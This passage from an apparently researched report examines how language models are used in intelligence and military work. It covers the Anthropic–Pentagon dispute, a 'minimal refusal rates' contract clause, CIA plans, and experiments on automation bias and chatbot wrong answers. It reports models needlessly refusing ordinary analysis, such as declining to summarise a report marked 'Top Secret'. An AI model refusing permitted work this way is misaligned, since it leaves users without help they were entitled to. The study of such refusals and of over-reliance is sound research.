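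The claim is also narrow. A model might refuse to summarise a report because a "Top Secret" marking makes it look like a leak. Training could remove that reaction without changing how the model responds to a question about roadside bombs. Anthropic's statement does not mention refusals over subject matter, which is the problem that questions like those in the EdgeRunner test raise.

There is little other evidence. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, apart from the negotiations over its terms, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, though a vendor has obvious reasons to say so. The Pentagon is better placed to judge, because it and the cloud companies test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work before approving it. The Pentagon may well have the refusal figures that Anthropic did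 not give the court.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

In 2026 The Intercept obtained Pentagon contract documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. One was version P00003 of a 2025 prototype deal with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. It committed OpenAI to testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version.

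An OpenAI spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed the clause in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the signed contract does not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government changed its account of whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

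The denials may well be true. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI's account is specific. It also fits OpenAI's statement in February that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. The Intercept is in a copyright lawsuit with OpenAI, which it discloses, but the document came from the Pentagon. Only the signed contract could settle the matter, and neither side gave The Intercept a copy. The later agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the Pentagon redacted all of that section's text.

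Even if OpenAI rejected the clause, the draft is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a promise about the model's behavior as well as permission to use it. The clause doesn't specify how low a "minimal" rate would be or which requests the model should answer. Its description might fit either a model that answers harmless questions about artillery ranges or one that helps plan an unlawful strike.

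### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds.

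Neither ban applied to ordinary foreign intelligence analysis, but they could matter in borderline cases, such as when an analyst tracing a foreign influence campaign wanted to sift through large numbers of American accounts. Losing Claude altogether was probably a bigger problem for government staff. The Treasury removed it within about a week, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic.

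The courts considered how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not do this. Deployed Claude models don't change, and Anthropic can't access them or shut them down. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, but said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

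In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under a different law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it voted 2–1 to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security functions, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on versions that never change, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

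The two courts' views of the technology are compatible, because Anthropic can't change a model analysts are already using but decides how to train its replacement. An agency that tests one version for refusals therefore has to test the next one too.

The appeals ruling remains in force. The California ruling concerned a separate designation, so it doesn't override the appeals ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

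### Who should set the limits

Officials argue that the government, not its suppliers, should decide how to use AI within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company whose product is embedded in military systems can't also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. Relying on such calls would be a serious weakness in an emergency, though the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

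Part of Anthropic's case to the Pentagon was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The reliability argument is the stronger one for a supplier to make, because a developer knows a lot about how its models fail. The surveillance argument is about what the law should be, and a private contract is a poor way to settle that. OpenAI largely concedes this point in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), where it writes that the democratic process should answer many of the most consequential questions. It supports legislation on military AI but also keeps its own contractual restrictions.

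Some critics fear that both approaches leave too few safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. This may be too pessimistic, since Mavi and colleagues reduced one older model's needless refusals while it still refused nearly all unlawful requests. Khlaaf also argues that the state, not companies, should make decisions about warfare, including decisions about guardrails.

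Her position depends on governments setting effective limits of their own, and the campaign group Privacy International doubts that they do. Its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* argues that British intelligence agencies use AI with few guardrails, partly because the government exempts them from many rules. The group had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements, so its evidence is better on the legal exemptions than on what the agencies do in practice. In the US case, Bot Mutiny quotes a warning from the dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

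This argument is mostly about weapons and domestic surveillance, where a refusal might protect someone. An analyst who asks how much ammunition a foreign army needs for a week-long offensive has a much stronger claim to an answer. A contract can distinguish these uses by purpose, as Anthropic's did when it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and banned autonomous warfare. Training and filters are less precise because they respond mainly to the wording of a request.

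### What the CIA has said it uses

The CIA's public statements are better evidence of what it plans than of how well its tools work. According to Privacy International, the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large collections of data. CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis gave more detail in a speech on 9 April 2026, which Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported.

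Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. This figure may include image recognition, translation and other systems, so it doesn't show how many analysts use language models. He also said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, describing the report as written without human involvement. Neither outlet explains what the report was about or whether anyone reviewed it before the CIA sent it out. If nobody did, that would be hard to reconcile with ODNI's rule that staff are responsible for the analysis they derive from AI.

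The CIA also plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms, and Semafor reports that Ellis expects them on all of the platforms within two years. They will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against tradecraft standards (presumably those in ICD 203), sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

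Ellis said that the assistants "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence product, and if an assistant drafts them, the analyst may accept a wrong one (a commission error). If an assistant sorts material and ranks an important report low, the analyst may miss it (an omission error). Ellis promises to keep a human in the process, but that protects against either error only if the analyst checks the evidence independently.

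In the same speech, Ellis said that "the whims of a single company" must not limit how the CIA uses AI, and that the agency wants several suppliers. He did not name Anthropic, but the Pentagon had excluded the company a month earlier. With several suppliers, the CIA could keep working if it lost one, and an analyst who got a refusal from one model might try another. The models may differ in what they decline and what they get wrong, so analysts would need to learn the weaknesses of each.

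The CIA won't wait for those weaknesses to disappear, according to its director, John Ratcliffe: "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026).

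## Experiments on following machine advice in national security tasks

The CIA's promise to keep a human in the process helps only if that person can tell good machine advice from bad. Military personnel have both trusted bad advice and rejected good advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automatic identification of aircraft failed and three people died. It attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of favouring the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian civilian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it.

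Both teams used a simple aircraft-identification task to measure these errors. Horowitz and Kahn ran it in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and *International Studies Quarterly* published their paper in 2024. Kahn and colleagues repeated it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. But the evidence that training caused the difference is weak, and the task is very different from written analysis.

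### The aircraft-identification task

The task has four steps:

1. Respondents learn to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practise on five clear images with no time limit, and find out each time whether they were right.
2. In each of ten further rounds, they have 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft is friendly or enemy. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features is completely hidden.
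3. They receive advice, such as that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as an enemy. The message also describes the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.
4. They see their first answer again and either keep it or switch.

The researchers randomly assigned whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, which label it carried, and whether it was right. The advice was therefore wrong about half the time, and its label was unrelated to its accuracy. In one of the nine conditions, respondents got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

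Because the first answer is recorded, researchers can see when someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice. Researchers can also compare how readily people follow a machine and a human analyst. If they follow both equally, they may be open to advice in general rather than especially trusting of machines.

These experiments are good evidence on how people treat wrong advice from a machine, but they don't show that people accept it because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn found that respondents switched most often for a well-tested human. They switched more often for an AI than for a human only when the adviser was still in testing. The West Point cadets switched at almost the same rate for an AI (6.5 percent) as for a human (6.1 percent).

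### AI background and switching

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. They thought people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would overestimate it, and people who know a lot would recognise its limits. To test this, they scored each respondent's AI background from 0 to 1. The score combined two quiz questions with questions about how much the person had heard about AI, whether they could program, and which everyday AI tools they used. The average score was about 0.22.

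They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the rounds with AI advice. In the 2023 version of the paper, the part that concerns AI background (B) is:

log-odds of switching = 1.289 · B − 1.547 · B² + other factors

The other factors include age, sex, education, politics, attitudes to AI, practice score, the difficulty of the round and the adviser's label. Because the coefficient on B² is negative, the curve rises and then falls. It peaks at B = 0.417, where its slope, 1.289 − 2 × 1.547 · B, equals zero.

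That peak is surprisingly high. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so in the model, switching increases with background for most of the sample. Simple averages, which ignore the other factors, peak much earlier, near the mean score. The evidence that switching rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for where it starts to fall.

The table shows the model's estimates of how often people switched after AI advice, in percent, for the overall score and its three components.

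| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AI background | 20 | 25 | 16 |
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Experience (programming and use of AI tools) | 20 | 25 | 18 |

These differences are modest, and the drop to 16 percent in the first row is partly an extrapolation. The coefficients give 16 percent for a score of 1, but no respondent scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the coefficients give about 19 percent, so the respondents with the most background switched about as often as those with none.

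The model also leaves out about a third of the rounds with AI advice, using 26,214 of 39,903. This is probably because many respondents either didn't state their politics or answered "don't know" to questions about their attitudes to AI. People with no opinion on AI probably know less about it than average, so the model may exclude many of the people needed to estimate the low end of the curve.

The most important limitation is that the model counts every switch, including those in which the AI corrected a mistake, so a switch isn't necessarily over-reliance. Many respondents also had good reason to take advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice images right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing loses little by deferring to an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively. Respondents who were better at the task deferred less. Those with a perfect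 practice score switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice image wrong.

An appendix to the paper has more direct evidence on over-reliance. For respondents who got fewer than three practice images right, Horowitz and Kahn compared how often switching to the AI's answer corrected a mistake with how often it introduced one. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent among people with little AI background to nearly 70 percent among those with the most. Background in AI may therefore help people choose when to switch, even if it doesn't make them switch less often. But the analysis compares different people at one moment, so it can't show that teaching someone about AI would improve their choices.

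### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues used the 702 respondents from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university as their comparison group. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because respondents could check those aircraft against the guide. They counted automation bias when a respondent switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended, which is a commission error.

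Their main percentages are shares of different sets of rounds:

| Result | Cadets (%) | Public (%) | Rounds in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9 | 9.0 | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong: 516 for cadets, 1,592 for the public |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4 | 45.1 | The same 516 and 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, adjusted for other factors | 8.3 | 18.2 | Only rounds in which the AI was wrong: 870 for both groups together |

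The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how often wrong advice misled people, because about half of the rounds in the denominator had correct advice. The adjusted rates are about twice as high, mainly because they exclude those rounds. Adjusting for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice score seems to have made little difference.

Even the 870 rounds appear to include some in which the respondent's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice matched it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the images correctly and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice overturned roughly 11 percent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 percent of the public's. This rough estimate suggests that the published rates, if anything, understate the gap between cadets and the public.

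The gap between cadets and the public is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 of these errors. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

The result on correct advice is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would reject correct advice less often than the public, and they concluded from the similar rates that the prediction was wrong. But they counted a rejection whenever the AI was right and the respondent didn't switch answers, which must include many rounds in which the respondent was already right and the AI agreed.

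The totals confirm this. The two groups together had 947 "rejections", but at most 1,238 rounds had correct advice, so if every rejection were real, respondents would have rejected at least 76 percent of the correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, at least three-quarters of their rejections were really agreement. The study therefore doesn't show whether cadets were as averse to correct advice as the public was, and it can't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

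Cadets also responded more than the public to the adviser's label. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. (Elsewhere, the paper reports overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, without explaining the difference, but the cadets still switched less.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the label as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Analysts should pay attention to honest test results, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so the cadets were responding only to a claim. An analyst with the same habit would be misled by a vendor that exaggerated its test results.

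### Whether training explains the gap

West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the results suggest that training to reduce automation bias could work, but added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

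The headline overstates the finding, because the study did not test anyone both before and after training. The two groups differed in many other ways, several of which could explain the gap.

Timing complicates the comparison between the cadets and the public. The public took the survey in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets took it in 2025, when many young people had already used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little, but they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. Such exposure would probably have affected other people of their age too.

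The cadets were also volunteers. The director of their international relations course emailed 529 of them, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. Those who took part may have been more careful than their classmates. They had more reason than the public to take the task seriously, since they expected to become army officers.

The groups were also loosely matched. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the comparison group. They attended a US academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries, and the adjusted rates don't account for country. Even a perfectly matched group of American students would differ from the cadets because they had chosen civilian life.

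Skill may be the most important difference. On the practice images, the public did little better than guessing, while the cadets got about three-quarters right. Someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly has a good reason to ignore an algorithm that calls it an enemy. Practice scores didn't predict errors in the regression, which counts against this explanation. But five images are a crude test of skill, so adjusting for the score may leave much of the effect of skill in place.

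AI knowledge is a poor explanation for the difference between cadets and the public. Once the researchers accounted for that difference, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were further along the 2022 study's curve, toward calibrated reliance. But the cadets' average background score was 0.41, almost at the fitted curve's peak. The comparison group averaged 0.25, so the curve predicts that cadets would switch slightly more often than the public, but they switched much less. The two papers calculate the score somewhat differently, but applying the older weights to the cadets gives about 0.39, which is still near the peak.

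The cadets' skill, motivation or general training in making decisions under pressure could each explain their results better than lessons about AI. An experiment that gave those lessons to randomly chosen cadets would provide much stronger evidence.

### When people can't check the answer

Other experiments have found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it.

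When the robot's advice contradicted their first answer, participants changed it 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online, which made them less accurate. In the laboratory, 72 percent of first answers were right, but only 54 percent of final answers were right when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

These rates are shares of disagreements, so they aren't directly comparable with the West Point percentages, but they are well above even the rough estimate of 35 percent for the public in the aircraft task. This is plausibly because participants couldn't look at the symbol again, whereas people in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the aircraft with the guide. Uncertainty clearly contributed, since participants who changed their answer had been less confident in it than those who kept theirs. The robot's human-like manner had little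 effect. Online, participants changed their answer 68 percent of the time when a talking humanoid robot disagreed with them and 65 percent when a plain machine did so in text.

When the robot agreed with participants, those who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random. An analyst who asks a model to check a draft could likewise become more confident, and report that higher confidence to the reader, without any new evidence.

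Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and the task did not resemble real targeting. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets in a more realistic setting. The cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then chose among five options in a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 48 percent of cadets changed their choice, with almost no difference between the robot and the human. When the assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

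This isn't evidence of automation bias, because nobody can say which of those choices was wrong. Some cadets might also have changed their minds if they had been asked again without any advice. But the result is a reason not to conclude from the West Point study that cadets generally resist advice. They may resist it when they can see the right answer but follow it when there is no clear answer, as with many intelligence questions.

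### Soldiers who distrust the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the largest of the military experiments. Researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. The aversion shrank when the system explained its recommendations.

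This is important evidence because the participants were serving in a military and the system resembled one in real use. It also makes it hard to argue that soldiers generally accept whatever a machine tells them. But aversion in targeting may not carry over to analysis. An officer has a strong reason to hesitate because approving a bad strike can be expected to kill civilians, while an analyst who copies a wrong date into a draft sees no such consequence and may not think of it as a decision. Holbrook and colleagues found a milder sign of the same caution about targeting, since their participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

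Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to find out what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such surveys are useful, but they are a poor substitute for these experiments because stated trust may not predict behaviour well. In the West Point study, cadets and the public had almost identical trust scores (0.61 and 0.59 out of 1), yet the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often.

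### From one-word advice to written analysis

None of these experiments tested analysts writing assessments with a language model. The adviser in the aircraft task only labeled aircraft as friendly or enemy, although Defense One described the cadets' errors as trusting a mistaken chatbot. Trials with language-model tools are closer to analysts' work, but the aircraft task gives researchers much tighter control.

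Every aircraft in the aircraft task has a known identity, which is the task's biggest advantage for researchers and its biggest difference from intelligence analysis. An analyst judging whether brigades at a border will attack can't check the answer until events decide it. The harder aircraft rounds are a better analogy because respondents couldn't verify the advice, and Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their error rates for that reason. In the nine-country survey, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds after AI advice, so the cadets' low error rate might not hold for questions they couldn't check.

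One-word advice also leaves only two options, following it or not. A model's assessment of the border might contain thirty claims, two of them false. The analyst could reject its conclusion that an attack is likely and still copy a wrong tank count. A measure based on switching would count this as independent judgment.

Analysts may also see the machine's answer before forming their own, whereas participants in the aircraft task had to commit to an answer first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments in which accuracy fell steeply when the AI was wrong. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first and receive it as a second opinion. If so, the aircraft task would understate the risk for an analyst who starts from a model's draft. On the other hand, participants may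 be more careless than an analyst whose name is on the report, because mistakes in an experiment have no consequences for them.

The machine's accuracy also matters. The aircraft adviser was right about half the time, whereas the models that Johns and colleagues tested on military law were right 81 to 95 percent of the time. More accurate advice does less harm overall, but it may also make analysts less likely to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

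Over-reliance can also come from an agency's rules. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, in which case the organisation is at fault, not an individual's bias. This was partly true of the Patriot accidents. An agency could create the same problem by setting deadlines that leave analysts no time to check a model's draft, and testing analysts individually would not reveal it.

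The aircraft task can't measure omission errors. Respondents who got no advice moved straight to the next round, so the experiment couldn't show whether a lack of advice led anyone to miss something. Respondents also looked at each image themselves, even though part of the aircraft was hidden, whereas an analyst who reads only a model's summary sees only what the model selected. If the summary leaves out a key report, the analyst has no first answer to defend and no wrong advice to reject.

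## Trials and surveys of language-model tools in analytic work

The search results, summaries and written answers that a language model gives analysts are harder to judge than a one-word label on an aircraft. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, describe what is probably the closest published trial to this kind of work. They gave 29 soldiers a set of news articles and half an hour to brief a commander, and those with an AI tool did clearly better. But the tool answered two of the questions wrongly, and they don't report how many soldiers accepted those answers. Other researchers have measured how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers, but they used logic puzzles rather than intelligence analysis.

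### The deepCOM trial

The tool, deepCOM, uses a language model for search and summaries. Users can type a full question and get an answer with references to the source texts. The tool also shortens reports to between a third and half of their length and highlights names, places, organisations and dates. One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, though they declare no conflict of interest.

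The task that Nitzl and colleagues gave soldiers was set in April 2017, a few days after a sarin attack killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Western governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said that a conventional air strike had hit a store of the gas held by insurgents. The soldiers had 50 news articles from German and foreign outlets. A third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing and a third were irrelevant. All of them contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so searching for those words could not separate the useful articles from the rest.

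The soldiers were students aged 20 to 33 on a German master's programme in intelligence and security. Nitzl and colleagues randomly assigned 14 of them to use deepCOM. The other 15 used the same interface with an ordinary keyword search, and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary. This was a fair comparison because military analysts usually have only keyword search on secure systems.

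The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions in a few key points, citing at least one source for each answer. They then had 5 minutes to rate how likely each of a list of statements about the attack and its aftermath was to be true, using NATO's five-point scale, and to rate their confidence, given the quality of the sources, as low, moderate or high. To create a marking scheme, Nitzl and colleagues had seven experienced military analysts do the same tasks with no AI tool and no time limit. The analysts took almost four hours on average.

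The deepCOM users scored 18.2 points on the written questions and the others scored 11.5, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Their probability estimates were also about 18 percent closer to the experts'. The evidence for this second difference is weaker (p = 0.047), and the difference came mainly from two of the six groups of statements. For example, the experts considered it highly unlikely that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most deepCOM users agreed, while the others on average rated it only unlikely.

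Agreement with experts does not guarantee accuracy, because the experts read the same 50 articles and could have made the same mistakes. For a disputed event, however, there may be no better standard.

The soldiers who used deepCOM gave better answers than the others but were no more confident in their sources. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the time limit left both groups aware of how much they hadn't read. This is mildly reassuring because Holbrook and colleagues found that a robot's random agreement made people more confident.

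### Ambiguous questions and wrong answers in the deepCOM trial

Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool helps mainly with direct, factual questions, and that the benefit falls as the material becomes more complex and ambiguous. They base this conclusion on which differences were statistically significant. The table adds up the average scores for their three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | With deepCOM | Without | Gain |
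|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 7.1 | 4.6 | 55% |
| Longer factual answers | 5.4 | 2.8 | 91% |
| Answers that require an argument | 5.7 | 4.1 | 40% |

As reported, the gain was smallest on the questions that required an argument, but it was largest on the questions of middling difficulty, not the simplest ones. With only 29 participants, a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Both groups of participants also ran short of time toward the end, where several of the harder questions were. The trial therefore gives only weak evidence about whether such tools help with ambiguous material.

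The wrong answers are better evidence of a weakness, and two of them were to trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was none. The other asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, and the experts' answer was also none. Both times deepCOM should have answered "none", but it found a passage that looked relevant and gave a wrong answer, despite including references to the sources.

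The soldiers probably didn't all copy these answers. The deepCOM users scored higher on 20 of the 21 questions, so they must have outscored the others on at least one of the two trick questions. However, some soldiers without the tool may have run out of time. The share of deepCOM users who gave the tool's wrong answers would directly measure commission errors, and Nitzl and colleagues could presumably still calculate it from their data.

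Omission errors are harder to trace. Users rated the automatic summaries the most suitable of the three functions, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the search. The summaries are made mostly by cutting parts of sentences, because earlier versions in which the model used its own words added information from its training. This reduces invention but can still remove an important detail, and the trial did not test whether this happened.

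Nitzl and colleagues also suggest that AI could save time, since the experts took almost four hours and the soldiers using deepCOM took 30 minutes. This is very weak evidence, because the soldiers had to stop at 30 minutes and scored below the experts on most questions.

### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, directly measured how people respond to wrong answers from a chatbot. They gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten.

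Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the model's answers with minimal scrutiny. They intend the term to be broader than automation bias and to describe people who stop reasoning for themselves altogether. But their main evidence is the number of commission errors, in which people adopted the model's wrong answers.

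The table shows the percentage of puzzles that participants solved in two of the three experiments.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Online, no incentives or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Online, with incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the laboratory, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time.

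The 80 percent figure exaggerates the harm, because participants without a chatbot also got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure, but it understates the effect of using the chatbot because it includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot's wrong answers affected only the puzzles on which participants opened the chat, they reduced accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points.

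Access to the chatbot also raised people's average self-rated confidence to 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Receiving more wrong answers from the chatbot did not significantly reduce people's confidence. This differs from the deepCOM result, perhaps because Nitzl and colleagues asked about confidence in light of the sources, which may have reminded the soldiers of what they had not read.

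### Incentives, feedback and time pressure

In one online experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered about half of the participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for the other group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they became better at telling good advice from bad.

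But participants given incentives and feedback also became much better at solving puzzles alone. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without incentives and feedback (from 42.4 to 30.7 percent) and by about 19 points with them (from 64.2 to 45.5 percent). The difference between these drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

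Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so it's unclear which of the two helped. This matters for intelligence agencies because they can reward accuracy but can't tell an analyst within seconds whether a judgment about a foreign army was correct.

In another experiment, participants with 30 seconds per puzzle solved fewer puzzles than those with unlimited time, but when they consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often (72 percent versus 75 percent). Deadlines could still harm analysts' work, because someone with 30 seconds for a puzzle may skip the chatbot, while an analyst with an hour to read 200 reports may have little choice but to use a summary.

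It is hard to say whether analysts would do better or worse than these participants. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and each wrong answer was one that people already found tempting. But anyone can check the price of a ball with simple arithmetic, which is not true of most intelligence judgments. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' argument that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments with seven short puzzles can't support a claim that broad.

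### Forecasting with a good and a bad assistant

Forecasting is closer to what analysts do, and the evidence there is more favourable to AI. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six figures for the following month, including the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. Each participant had one of three assistants:

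- a GPT-4 Turbo model with instructions to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good forecasting record;
- the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, which are how often similar events happened in the past;
- a much weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts, which served as the control.

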